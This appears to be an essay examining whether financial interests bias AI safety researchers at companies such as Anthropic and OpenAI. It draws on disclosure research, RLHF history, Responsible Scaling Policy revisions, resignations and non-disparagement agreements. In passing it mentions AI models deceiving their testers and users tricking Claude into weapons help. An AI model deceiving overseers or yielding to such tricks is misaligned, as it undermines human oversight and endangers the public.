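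Other experiments have found that disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that it works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Real advisers are often sincere, which makes their bias harder to see and correct. The students in the coin experiment were also anonymous, whereas safety researchers sign their essays. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, repeated the coin task with advisers who had reputations to protect and still concluded that compulsory disclosure can make matters worse. They also thought it might be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

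Expert readers may do no better than students. *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised trial at a medical journal, with 838 reviewers and 1,480 real manuscripts. For each paper, some reviewers received the authors' declarations of conflicts and others did not. Reviewers who saw the declarations rated the papers at 2.74 out of 5 on average, and those who didn't at 2.70. Even when the authors had declared a conflict, reviewers who knew about it gave slightly higher scores, though the difference could be due to chance. In a later survey, the reviewers said conflicts of interest were important and that they could correct for them.

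The trial was large enough to rule out an effect that would matter to the journal's editors, but many of the conflicts were mild. Only 115 of the 525 papers with a declared conflict reported money from a company, and many of the others had grants from governments or non-profits. Reviewers also weren't told how to use the information. They could reasonably have judged each study on its methods alone, but Lundh and colleagues' review suggests that this would miss much of a sponsor's influence.

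John and colleagues point out that disclosure can be useful in other ways. Editors can send a paper for extra checking, outsiders can study how funding relates to findings, and researchers may avoid conflicts they would have to declare. For example, outsiders would need to know which AI researchers hold equity to study whether those researchers make more optimistic forecasts than others. Disclosure therefore seems more useful for deciding what to check than for deciding how far to discount a claim.

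### Industry ties in AI research

Ties to industry are common in AI research. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) found a conflict of interest in about one in three peer-reviewed papers on natural language processing, the field that produced today's chatbots. The paper takes no position on whether these ties are harmful. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, 2025) examined about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. Industry-funded papers had a growing influence on other research and increasingly cited other industry-funded papers.

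Neither result shows that funding made any paper's conclusions less accurate. Companies can afford the computing power that some influential experiments need, so their papers may attract citations because they are useful. The citation pattern is more worrying as a source of motivated reasoning, because researchers who mostly read work from companies with similar interests are less likely to encounter objections to those companies' assumptions.

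Control over evidence may matter more than funding. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) points out that technology companies produce and control the data scientists need to study their products, and also pay for much of the research. A university can run its own trial of a drug on sale, but it needs an AI company's help to study an unreleased model or the company's internal records of what went wrong.

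*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) goes further and compares the influence of large technology companies with that of the tobacco industry. It also alleges that a 2024 article, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, did not disclose the industry affiliations of 5 of its 17 authors, including a vice-president at Meta and the cofounders of several AI companies. Several of these affiliations were public knowledge, and the allegation does not show that the ties changed what the article recommended.

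Outsiders can learn little from paper and citation counts about what company safety teams leave out. A team might publish ten sound papers on making chatbots refuse dangerous requests and never examine whether its company should train the next model. Each paper would pass peer review, and the bias would lie in the choice of questions, as it may in drug trials. Marks has given a rare inside account of such omissions. His reasons for publishing less included the commercial value of some results, but his account covers only one team. To measure the problem, an outsider would need a list of the projects that each team considered, started, dropped and kept private. Medical researchers partly address this problem by describing trials in public registers before running them. AI companies could register their planned safety tests too, although a register would still omit tests that nobody proposed.

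### Where the comparison with medicine fails

Lundh and colleagues could measure the effect of sponsorship because medicine has thousands of similar trials, most of which name their funders and end with a result. Research on making advanced AI safe has few studies of this kind. Researchers can count how often a model deceives its testers today, but they have no set of completed cases showing which methods keep a much more capable model under control. Without settled outcomes, nobody can calculate whether company staff are wrong more often than independent researchers, or by how much.

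Independent researchers are also harder to find, since many outside researchers rely on the companies' goodwill or campaign against them. Comparing company researchers with these outsiders would measure how much two groups differ when each has a stake in the answer, and the truth might lie between their views or outside that range.

It is clear which result the sponsor of a drug trial wants, but less clear what an AI company wants from its safety research. A finding that its model can deceive people might frighten customers and invite regulation, but it might also convince investors that the model is powerful. A reader trying to correct for the company's interest may therefore not know in which direction to adjust.

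Safety researchers also differ from tobacco consultants in that they may die if they are wrong. For those who believe that AI could kill everyone, this is a strong reason to get the answer right, and it might outweigh any amount of company stock. The auditors' case gives some reason to doubt that. They risked lawsuits and disgrace, but Moore and colleagues argue that distant and uncertain penalties may not counteract immediate rewards, especially when honesty means disappointing the people one works with every day.

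One person's honesty also has very little effect on her own survival. Suppose the warning that would cost the researcher $1 million in stock would lower the chance of extinction by one in a million. If she values her own life at $10 million, the warning is worth $10 to her, so on self-interest alone she should keep quiet. But the same warning would save 8,000 lives on average in a world of 8 billion people, so she has an overwhelming reason to speak if she cares about everyone else. The risk to her own life therefore does little to offset her financial interest, and readers are relying on her concern for other people.

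Fear can also distort a safety researcher's judgment. If she thinks she may die in an AI disaster, she has every reason to hope that it is unlikely or that her work is helping to prevent it. A tobacco consultant who doubted his conclusions could stop smoking and avoid smoky rooms, but she has no similar way to protect herself, so believing that her tests work may be the most comforting option she has.

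## Did the stated reasons hold up? The record at AI companies

AI safety has no collection of finished trials, but some people at AI companies explained their choices years ago, and readers can now compare those reasons with what happened. If stating reasons exposes bias, we would expect these people to have either acted as their reasons implied or openly revised them. Critics often cite three cases: Paul Christiano's work on RLHF, Anthropic's reported early intention not to push AI capabilities forward, and Anthropic's policy on when it would hold back a dangerous model.

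### Christiano's reasons for RLHF

Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 until he left at the start of 2021. He explained why in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023), published two months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. He did not expect simple RLHF to be enough for very capable AI, because people may not be able to tell good actions from ones that only look good. He saw it as a step towards methods that might handle this problem, such as debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge. Those methods also need a model to learn from expensive human judgments, which most machine learning researchers he talked to before 2017 thought was impractical.

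If this was a good reason, the more advanced methods should have followed fairly soon, and RLHF should not have sped up AI much in the meantime.

Christiano had planned to get RLHF working on language models by mid-2018 and to have a prototype of a more advanced method by the end of that year. He says both schedules were about 2.5 times too optimistic. In the comments on his essay, he admitted a bigger miscalculation. He had expected debate and similar methods to start giving interesting results with a smaller version of GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, but he was off by a factor of about 100. He said this supported the best argument against his work's value, that he could have waited for someone else to develop RLHF and worked on methods suited to small models.

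Ngo is harsher in *What just happened?*, writing that, to a first approximation, the "next thing" after RLHF never came. He knows of only two attempts at OpenAI to do more principled research on supervising AI that people cannot easily check, and says neither went very far.

A commenter thought Christiano's career counted against Ngo's suspicion of motives, because it would be surprising for someone who mainly wanted money, prestige or influence to leave OpenAI for a small organisation doing theory. Ngo answered that returns diminish after a few years at a leading company, so leaving is not very inconsistent with his account. He may be right, but if both staying and leaving fit his account, Christiano's departure can't be used to test it.

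### How much ChatGPT owed to RLHF

ChatGPT used RLHF and drew a lot of money into AI. In his essay, Christiano argued that RLHF did not yet matter much commercially, because a model that imitates good answers works nearly as well.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He thought RLHF was roughly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had done as much to advance AI as $10 billion of investment. He said he had argued for two years that RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling AI, and that this was the main crux in his conversations with people who defended the work. He recalled, though he said he might be misremembering, that Christiano had thought a large effect unlikely because people trying to advance capabilities would already have been working on RLHF if it were that valuable. He added that some of the discussion was online.

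The two sides had identified a crux before the event, but they apparently never agreed how large an effect would settle it. Christiano replied that he had always expected somebody to develop RLHF sooner or later. He attributed ChatGPT's success more to its conversational format, its ease of use, and the public's not having noticed how good language models had become.

Christiano and Habryka disagreed less once they compared numbers. Christiano had called the $10 billion figure totally unreasonable. Habryka then explained that he was counting $200 billion to $500 billion a year as investment in AI, so $10 billion was only 2% to 5% of the total, and Christiano said he could probably agree to that. Christiano guessed that the release of ChatGPT had brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks and Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks, though nobody can measure either figure.

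In a footnote he added later, Christiano guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models put him among the 100 people who did most to speed up AI between 2017 and 2020, though not among the top ten. He also guessed that this work would make powerful AI arrive a few days sooner. Ngo is right that the original essay did not mention ChatGPT, but Christiano discussed it at length in the comments.

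Ngo's main evidence that Christiano played down RLHF comes from a paper that Christiano co-wrote. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, turned GPT-3 into a model called InstructGPT in three steps:

1. Contractors wrote examples of good answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This is supervised training.
2. Contractors ranked several answers to the same request, and a separate model learned to predict their rankings.
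3. The model from step 1 practised giving answers that the separate model would score highly.

RLHF adds steps 2 and 3. The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to answers from GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Ngo quotes this result to dispute Christiano's claim that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect with supervised training alone. In brackets, he describes the larger model as already having had supervised training.

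But the headline result compares InstructGPT with a GPT-3 that had not been trained on the contractors' data. It combines the effects of all three steps, so it does not show how much RLHF added to supervised training. Ngo also quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as saying that raw language models were not compelling to talk to and that a real chatbot needed RLHF, but that comparison has the same limitation.

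Another result in the paper gives Christiano some support. The contractors preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time when both models had 175 billion parameters. They still preferred it 71% of the time when the researchers put a few examples in GPT-3's prompt to help it follow instructions.

Beth Barnes, who founded the AI testing organisation METR, thought the comparison with the much larger model probably made InstructGPT look better than it was, because it had been trained to please the people judging it. Ouyang and colleagues had made a preliminary check with contractors who had produced none of the training data, and these contractors preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. This answers the simplest form of the objection, though ordinary users might still have different tastes from hired raters. Ngo first wrote that Barnes's objection did not change his point much, then conceded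 that it could plausibly reduce the hundredfold difference in size "a long way". He still thought Christiano should have discussed the paper, if only to explain why its result was misleading.

Another comparison is Microsoft's Bing chatbot of early 2023, nicknamed Sydney. It apparently had no RLHF, and it behaved so erratically that Habryka called it economically unviable. Someone replied that Microsoft had trained it poorly, since it repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not. Habryka offered to bet that if Microsoft tried to fix the chatbot with supervised training alone, its failures would remain much worse than ChatGPT's. A similar bet made in 2020 about the first commercial chatbots could have settled much of the argument.

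Christiano left inconvenient evidence out of the essay and still stands behind his basic justification, which could suggest rationalization, but he also admitted errors and put numbers on his own contribution, which could be read as honest updating. Circumstances also changed in a way few people foresaw. Even Habryka raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half when he learned how fast its audience was growing. Marks mostly sides with Christiano. There is good evidence that Christiano misjudged how soon the next methods would work, because he says so himself. The evidence that he was rationalizing about ChatGPT is weaker than Ngo suggests, partly because the result Ngo relies on does not isolate RLHF.

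### Anthropic and the frontier

The evidence that Anthropic once intended not to advance AI capabilities comes mostly from people's memories of private conversations. The writer Gwern Branwen recalled discussing the company's plans with Dario Amodei in October 2022. He understood that Anthropic would build models as capable as any in the world for safety research, but would release only second-best ones and let other companies release better ones first. Moskovitz, the early investor, reportedly believed the company had an explicit policy of this kind, but his statement saying so is no longer online. A critic of Anthropic reports that a former executive of FTX, another early investor, had the same impression.

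These accounts agree enough that Amodei probably said something of the sort, but they do not show whether he was making a promise or describing his plans at the time.

The company was more guarded in public. In March 2023 it wrote that it must make every effort to keep safety research from speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology, but also warned that too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying systems far behind the best ones. It set no limit on what it would release, so readers could not have used the statement to tell whether its policy later changed.

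For a while, Anthropic did what its investors expected. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for research while OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Its next model, Claude 2, was weaker than OpenAI's GPT-4, but that is little evidence of an intention to hold back, because a company that tried to lead and failed would also have released a weaker model. The 2022 decision is better evidence because it was probably expensive. One commenter on Ngo's essay thought that if Anthropic had launched first, Claude might now be the chatbot that everyone uses. Amodei has said that the company waited to avoid speeding up the race. The commenter wanted to hear this from somebody with less at stake, but Ngo gives Anthropic credit for the decision.

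In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which the company presented as an advance on the best existing models. Its later releases have also regularly advanced the state of the art.

A LessWrong writer who asked several employees about the change recalled their answer. They said that holding back had never been an explicit commitment, and had perhaps been one of the company's practical priorities a couple of years earlier. The writer listed six explanations for the mismatch with what investors remembered:

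- The listeners had read too much into what Amodei said.
- He had expressed himself badly.
- He had changed his mind.
- He had been vague on purpose, to reassure people without committing himself.
- He had lied.
- He had confused or deceived himself.

The writer thought that even poor communication would be a serious fault in someone raising huge sums to build a dangerous technology. The employees' answer fits several of these explanations, including the innocent ones. Anthropic could also have changed its plans because ChatGPT had already started the race, making it less useful to hold back. That would have been a reasonable argument to publish when Claude 3 Opus came out. Critics complain that the company neither said plainly that its policy had changed nor denied ever having had one.

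### The Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is much better documented. Holden Karnofsky, who led its largest revision, explains the changes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). In the comments on that essay, one reader recalled Anthropic employees repeatedly telling them that the policy, unlike any vague promises about the frontier, was an explicit commitment and that outsiders should hold the company to it.

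The policy originally required the company to have matching protections in place if a model reached a given level of capability. For example, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections are for models that might help a novice make chemical or biological weapons. When Anthropic revised the policy in October 2024, it wrote in *Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) that it was keeping its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

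Anthropic (2026) keeps a public list of the versions:

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | First version |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | More flexible rules; tests every six months instead of every three |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | A new threshold for weapons capabilities; two thresholds for automating AI research instead of one |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
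| 3.0 | February 2026 | Complete rewrite, with published safety goals and risk reports |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | A clearer threshold for AI research; a statement that the company remains free to pause |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside review of risk reports |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | A revised threshold for chemical and biological weapons |

Anthropic has been fairly open about some of its failures. In October 2024 it reported finishing one round of tests three days late and leaving basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities out of some tests. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It also doubled the time allowed between tests, saying this would avoid rushed work. That explanation is plausible, but the change also made such deadlines easier to meet.

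Anthropic made the May 2025 change, which it called a minor revision, in the same month it first activated its ASL-3 protections. Karnofsky says people inside the company had disagreed about what the security standard required. Some thought it meant stopping even technically skilled employees with authorised access from stealing a model, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. Readers would have wanted a very good explanation if the imagined safety researcher had narrowed her crux in the month it first applied.

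Version 3.0 went much further. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower of the two thresholds for automating AI research. It admitted that this was becoming harder to rule out and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later it published version 3.0, which rewrote the policy.

Anthropic announced that version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy would make the company's decisions more transparent and accountable. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, described it as abandoning many commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Both descriptions can be true, because a company can publish more about its risks while promising less about what it will do.

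One of Anthropic's reasons was competition. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, summarises the argument in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*: if Anthropic slowed down to put protections in place and its rivals did not, less responsible companies could take the lead, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research.

### Karnofsky's explanation

Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, before he joined Anthropic. He says he wanted them to push companies to work on protections, try out practices that governments could later require, and help people agree about the risks. He says he never meant them to make one company stop while others carried on.

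METR's original description partly supports Karnofsky. It allowed a company to continue despite the danger if others were racing ahead and the company had exhausted other ways to prevent the risk. But the company would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was using this escape clause and that its own work was no longer safe. Karnofsky now thinks this language was too strong.

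He gives a practical reason for that. He had imagined that tests would show when a model passed a clear danger threshold, but the evidence turned out to be much less clear. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after further work that included a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He thinks a company that stopped in this "grey zone" would mostly look as though it were raising a false alarm.

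Karnofsky also thinks the old policy worked well only when its goals were within reach. It made many teams cooperate to stop users from tricking Claude into helping with weapons, and he believes Anthropic would not have built such strong defences without it. The next levels seemed to require protection against attackers backed by governments. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years, and he saw no plausible way to be ready without a pause, perhaps of several years, or restrictions with a similar effect.

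Karnofsky writes that Anthropic's risk assessment felt "subject to distortive pressures". GovAI explains that the company had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, since doing so would trigger very costly measures or even a pause.

That creates a problem for the explicit-reasoning norm. Supporters want authors to face a penalty when a crux fails, because otherwise people can ignore the failure. But a larger penalty gives the author a stronger reason to conclude that the crux has not failed. A company can reduce this pressure by removing the penalty, as Anthropic largely did, or by letting someone else decide whether the condition is met. Version 3.2 moves slightly towards outside judgment by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust request reviews of the risk reports and approve the reviewers.

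Karnofsky accepts that stopping unilaterally might one day be Anthropic's best option, but he opposes committing to it beforehand. He says the decision would depend on the evidence, the political situation and much else. Version 3.1 similarly lets Anthropic pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, without saying what would oblige it to. This keeps the company from having to follow a bad rule, but outsiders also cannot point to a capability level at which it must pause.

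Anthropic gave up the condition as it was about to become extremely expensive, and the new reasoning lets the company keep growing, which could suggest rationalization. Karnofsky acknowledges that vague policies leave more room for motivated reasoning, but he argues that rigid ones can force people to do things that don't improve safety.

Several facts suggest an honest change of mind. He says he had argued for the change for about a year. He takes significant responsibility for it, and says Anthropic is to blame for giving the impression that it had bound itself to stop. The company published the old and new texts, so anyone can compare them.

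By his own account, changed circumstances explain less of the revision. He says that neither a sudden rise in danger nor a recent loss of hope for regulation prompted it, and that its main purpose was to fix design flaws. This is candid, since blaming events would have been easier. However, the escape clause shows that in 2023 he and METR had already considered rivals who would not slow down, so competition was not a new problem.

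Readers also disagree about whether Karnofsky has been consistent. The commenter who complained about employees' statements made an exception for his, finding them clear and steady over the years. Another commenter disagreed, pointing out that Karnofsky had written a report called *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*.

### Corrections by the critics

Ngo also had to correct his own account. In *What just happened?* he contrasted outsiders who had kept dangerous ideas to themselves with Amodei, who he said was unwilling to hold back even the "scaling laws" paper. The paper was published while Amodei was at OpenAI. It showed that language models improve predictably as they grow, and helped persuade other researchers that very capable AI might be near.

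A commenter pointed out that OpenAI had withheld the paper for about six months. Another had heard from a well-placed source that Amodei had opposed publishing it. Ngo replied that he had no inside information and had inferred Amodei's attitude from Amodei's role as team leader and senior author of the paper. He still suspected that the source was being too charitable, but he withdrew the claim and marked the retraction in the essay.

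Ngo did roughly what he asks of others. He made a claim in public, people with better information challenged it, and he publicly withdrew it. Withdrawing it was probably easy, because his argument did not depend on it. He also kept an earlier passage that treats the paper's release as some evidence that Amodei had no coherent plan.

Ngo's examples of restraint also need care. He praised an outsider who had known early about chain-of-thought prompting (having a model write out its reasoning to improve its answers) and had not publicised it widely. A researcher who had also urged colleagues to keep the technique quiet replied that it was unclear whether this had made any difference. The researcher was unsure about doing the same again and, although the episode reflected well on them, did not think it was great evidence for Ngo's position.

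### Scoring without agreed rules

Nobody decided beforehand what would count as keeping or breaking any of these commitments, so different reasonable standards can lead to opposite verdicts. Anthropic kept to its scaling policy as written, since the text always allowed revisions, but it broke a commitment if the standard is what employees told outsiders to expect. Karnofsky meets Ngo's standard, which is that people should say publicly when they have changed their cruxes.

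Choosing the rule for judging a company after it has acted helps critics as much as companies. A researcher who waits until December to pick her sign of success can nearly always claim she succeeded. Similarly, a critic can usually find a rule that faults a company that has behaved reasonably, and a defender can just as easily find one that clears it.

Some findings do not depend on the choice of rule. Christiano's more advanced methods took longer than he had planned, and he acknowledged it. Anthropic went from holding back its first model to releasing some of the most capable ones in the world. It had also committed not to proceed without adequate safeguards, and it replaced that commitment with goals and reports. It narrowed its security standard in the same month it activated ASL-3 protections. None of this reveals why anyone acted as they did, since an honest person may also realize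 that a promise was a mistake when keeping it becomes difficult.

The three cases are also a poor sample. People discuss them because critics think they went wrong, while probably nobody has written essays about a researcher who gave a reason in 2019 and turned out to be right. To estimate how often stated reasons fail, someone would have to list every public justification from a given year, including the forgotten ones, and have people judge whether each held up without knowing who wrote it. Nobody appears to have made such a list.

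## What people said after leaving, against their interest, or under restrictions

Another way to look for bias is to compare people who have money at stake with people who have given it up. If owning stock makes company staff underrate the danger of AI, people who leave without stock should describe a greater danger than those who stay. Within one week in September 2026, several current and former Anthropic employees spoke publicly about the chance that AI will kill everyone, which allows a direct comparison.

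### Two departures from Anthropic

Jacob Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text. His job was to make models more capable, so he was not a safety researcher. On 8 September he announced that he had resigned from Anthropic and said that neither it nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly. Nolan reports that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not taken in what was at stake for civilisation, while Anthropic's understood it well but felt they had to win the race because no rival would be as responsible.

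According to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, Coxon left after four months, two months before any of his stock would have vested. He pointed out that he no longer gained from a higher valuation of Anthropic. He still holds equity in OpenAI, which gives him a reason to be lenient with it, yet he criticised its staff more harshly than Anthropic's. He also told Axios that he worried Anthropic might cut corners later, but that he had not seen it compromise safety to outlast its competitors. Someone who only wanted to hurt a former employer would probably have left out the second point.

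*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Coxon is leaving the AI industry altogether, so he has no new employer to please. But a person who has just given up a lot of money has a reason to believe the sacrifice was necessary. Coxon had also spent only four months at Anthropic, so he had seen less of the company than most of the people he was describing.

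Joe Benton more closely matches the imagined researcher, because he worked on Anthropic's safety team until late August, when he left to join the evaluator METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) writes that competition pushes every leading company to underinvest in safety, and that AI could permanently disempower humanity within a few years. He does not urge his former colleagues to follow him. He says many of them feel trapped, because less conscientious people will replace them if they stop, and they may be taking part in enormous harm if they continue.

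Benton does not say whether he still owns Anthropic stock, so he may still have a financial stake in the company. His new job at METR also gives him an interest in his conclusion that AI companies should submit to independent assessments, because METR carries them out. He may have joined METR because he already believed this, but readers who discount what company staff say because of their interests have reason to make some allowance for his too.

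### What colleagues who stayed were saying

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and used to manage Benton, agreed with Coxon in a public reply. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He said he believed Anthropic was trying its best, but that it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Marks, writing in a personal capacity, said researchers had no reliable way to align AI systems, and that companies kept building them because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

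A few days later, Amodei said on CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed (paddo, 2026, *I Agree With Jacob*). So the people who had left and those who had stayed did not obviously disagree about how dangerous AI is.

They differed more on what to do about it. Coxon, who had no Anthropic stock, thought the solution might require a temporary ban on improving models. Benton thought that holding progress to its present pace could be a win. Amodei, who had billions of dollars in Anthropic stock, had just published an essay calling for the industry to pace itself, but wrote that this did not mean halting training or technical progress. Financial bias could explain why Coxon was open to the most drastic remedy and Amodei ruled it out. Honest disagreement could explain it too, since someone who thinks a ban may be necessary has more reason to leave a company that keeps training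 models.

paddo thinks Coxon's warning spread so widely because people still at the companies confirmed it. The first post had 169 million views within five days, compared with about 6 million for Jan Leike's when he left OpenAI in 2024. That explanation is plausible, though view counts measure attention and not belief. The confirmation was also a little thinner than paddo suggests. He counts Benton among the current staff who backed Coxon, but Benton had already left.

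In a post from that week, quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic's Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (2026), Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words for the press to sound sensible, but express fear in private. If he is right, their interests affect what they say more than what they believe. Marks wrote the same week that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Senior employees usually own the most stock, so if money simply biased people's views, they would be the least concerned.

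Marks was giving an impression, not reporting a survey. The pattern could also come from who joined first. Benton points out that Hubinger has worked on these problems for almost a decade, since long before language models made anyone rich. People like him held their beliefs before they received their stock, which is evidence that the stock did not produce the beliefs. It does not show what they would think today if they owned none.

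### Frank about the danger, biased about the job

Hubinger's estimate looks like a statement against interest. Anthropic had filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June, and investors might have hesitated to buy shares in a company whose head of alignment science thought AI could kill them.

Hubinger probably risked less by saying he was frightened than it seems. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that he considers current models, the ones Anthropic sells, low-risk. If his colleagues are as frightened as Benton says, he also lost little standing among them. His admission that Anthropic had no plan is more telling, because finding one is a large part of his job.

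Neither remark is much evidence about whether working at Anthropic does good. Suppose the imagined researcher puts the chance of extinction at 10%. In a world of 8 billion people, her work saves 8 million lives on average if it lowers that chance by a hundredth, to 9.9%, and causes as many deaths if it raises the chance to 10.1%. She could give the same honest estimate of the danger in both cases, and any motivated reasoning would affect only her belief about whether her work lowers or raises it.

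A higher estimate of the risk can even make the job easier to defend. If she puts the chance of extinction at 50% and still believes that she lowers it by a hundredth, to 49.5%, she will think she is saving 40 million lives. Coxon says Anthropic's staff argue that they must build the technology because nobody else will do it responsibly. That argument is also more persuasive the more dangerous the technology is.

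Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* makes a harsher version of this point about company leaders. It contrasts tobacco companies, which denied that smoking was harmful, with AI companies, which it says warn of catastrophe and then present themselves as the people who can be trusted to prevent it. The article calls this safety-washing. The charge is hard to prove against any individual, because a sincere person could reach the same conclusion by the same steps. But it does explain why warnings of extinction are poor evidence that a company is putting safety before money.

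A researcher would give stronger evidence by admitting, for instance, that her own project had sped up AI or that her own company should not train its next model. Christiano came close when he ranked himself among the people who had done most to speed up AI, but he had already left OpenAI. Carlsmith did so while joining Anthropic, when he wrote that the company might one day need to drop out of the race.

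### The employees' open letter

*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 letter signed by 1,171 employees of the leading AI companies, asked for tools to pace automated AI development. It warned that AI might soon advance too fast for people to understand or control it, and said that competition made it hard for any company or country to slow down alone.

These employees took very little risk by signing. Stan (2026) reports in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the letter, and that it does not call for anyone to slow down now. Amodei signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, so most signatories were agreeing with their bosses. The proposal also might not hurt the companies' share prices. Limits that bound everyone might cut the leaders' growth, but they could also stop rivals from catching up.

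Some of the personal comments go further than the letter. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion and wrote that, to survive, people must coordinate to slow it down. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. But only 76 signatories, about one in 15, added a comment.

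Far fewer company staff signed the *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public strongly supported it. A commenter who asked Carlsmith why he hadn't signed noted that several employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had. Compared with the 1,171 who signed the other letter, so few may have signed this one because they had honest doubts about a ban, or because it is much easier to sign something your employer has endorsed.

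Carlsmith's answer shows that a missing signature does not always mean opposition to a ban. He supports a global ban of the right kind, but he was unsure about making public support a condition, wanted to think it through in writing, and had not found the time. He said he might still sign.

### Promises not to criticise

Daniel Kokotajlo is the best-known example of someone risking money to speak freely. He left OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. In its exit documents, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it and to keep the promise itself secret. Those who refused could lose equity that had already vested. Kokotajlo refused, and estimated that the equity would have made up at least 85% of his family's net worth.

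Kokotajlo expected to lose money he had already earned, which is stronger evidence of sincerity than Coxon's resignation, but it isn't evidence that his forecasts are accurate. He later told the *New York Times* that he put the chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity at 70%, an estimate he could sincerely believe and still be far too pessimistic.

The journalist Kelsey Piper reported the terms in *Vox* in May 2024. Altman said he was embarrassed by them and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Within days the company told former employees that it would not take back theirs, and released them from the promise unless it bound both sides. Kokotajlo's refusal therefore cost him much less than he had expected. In October 2024 OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns, but former staff still may not disclose confidential information.

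Anthropic had used similar agreements more narrowly. In mid-2024 Habryka wrote that he knew from private information that the company had asked some employees to sign non-disparagement agreements and keep them secret. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic cofounder, replied that the company had never tied such agreements to vested equity, but had routinely included them in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States. He said that Anthropic was removing them, that anyone who had signed one was free to say so, and that the company would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

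Agreements not to criticize a company mislead the public more when they are secret. Suppose 100 people leave a company, 40 of them think it is reckless, and 30 of those 40 sign a promise to keep quiet. The public hears from ten critics and may assume that the other 90 had no complaints. If people know about the promises, they can at least stop treating silence as approval.

Current staff also feared the consequences. In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 others published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which asked companies to give up non-disparagement agreements and let employees raise concerns without retaliation. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. Two years later OpenAI's chief scientist put his name to *Pacing the Frontier*, but that letter did not criticise his employer.

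### Rules for people who stay

Current employees face different limits. Before he joined Anthropic, Carlsmith agreed with its communications team that he would get the company's approval for public writing about his work there. He can write freely about anything else, including AI, as long as he makes clear that he speaks only for himself, and he keeps the team informally updated on any AI writing he plans to publish. He thought the arrangement was good but expected social pressure, confidential information and lack of time to cause some friction.

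These terms are generous for a large company, and they protect his freedom to say that AI is dangerous. But they also let Anthropic stop him from discussing what his own work achieves, which is the subject outsiders most need to hear about. Under the same terms, the imagined researcher could publish her estimate of the chance of extinction without asking anyone, but she would need approval to publish her promise to resign if her team's tests changed nothing.

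OpenAI's process sounds stricter. A former employee who spoke anonymously to Transformer described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who checked papers and blog posts for anything unflattering. Most of their comments were about how the work would look rather than whether it was right. The former employee said the review influenced which projects people took on, because nobody wants to spend months on something the company may not let them publish. A former OpenAI researcher also told Transformer that the company set a much lower standard for claims about how good AI will be than for claims about its downsides.

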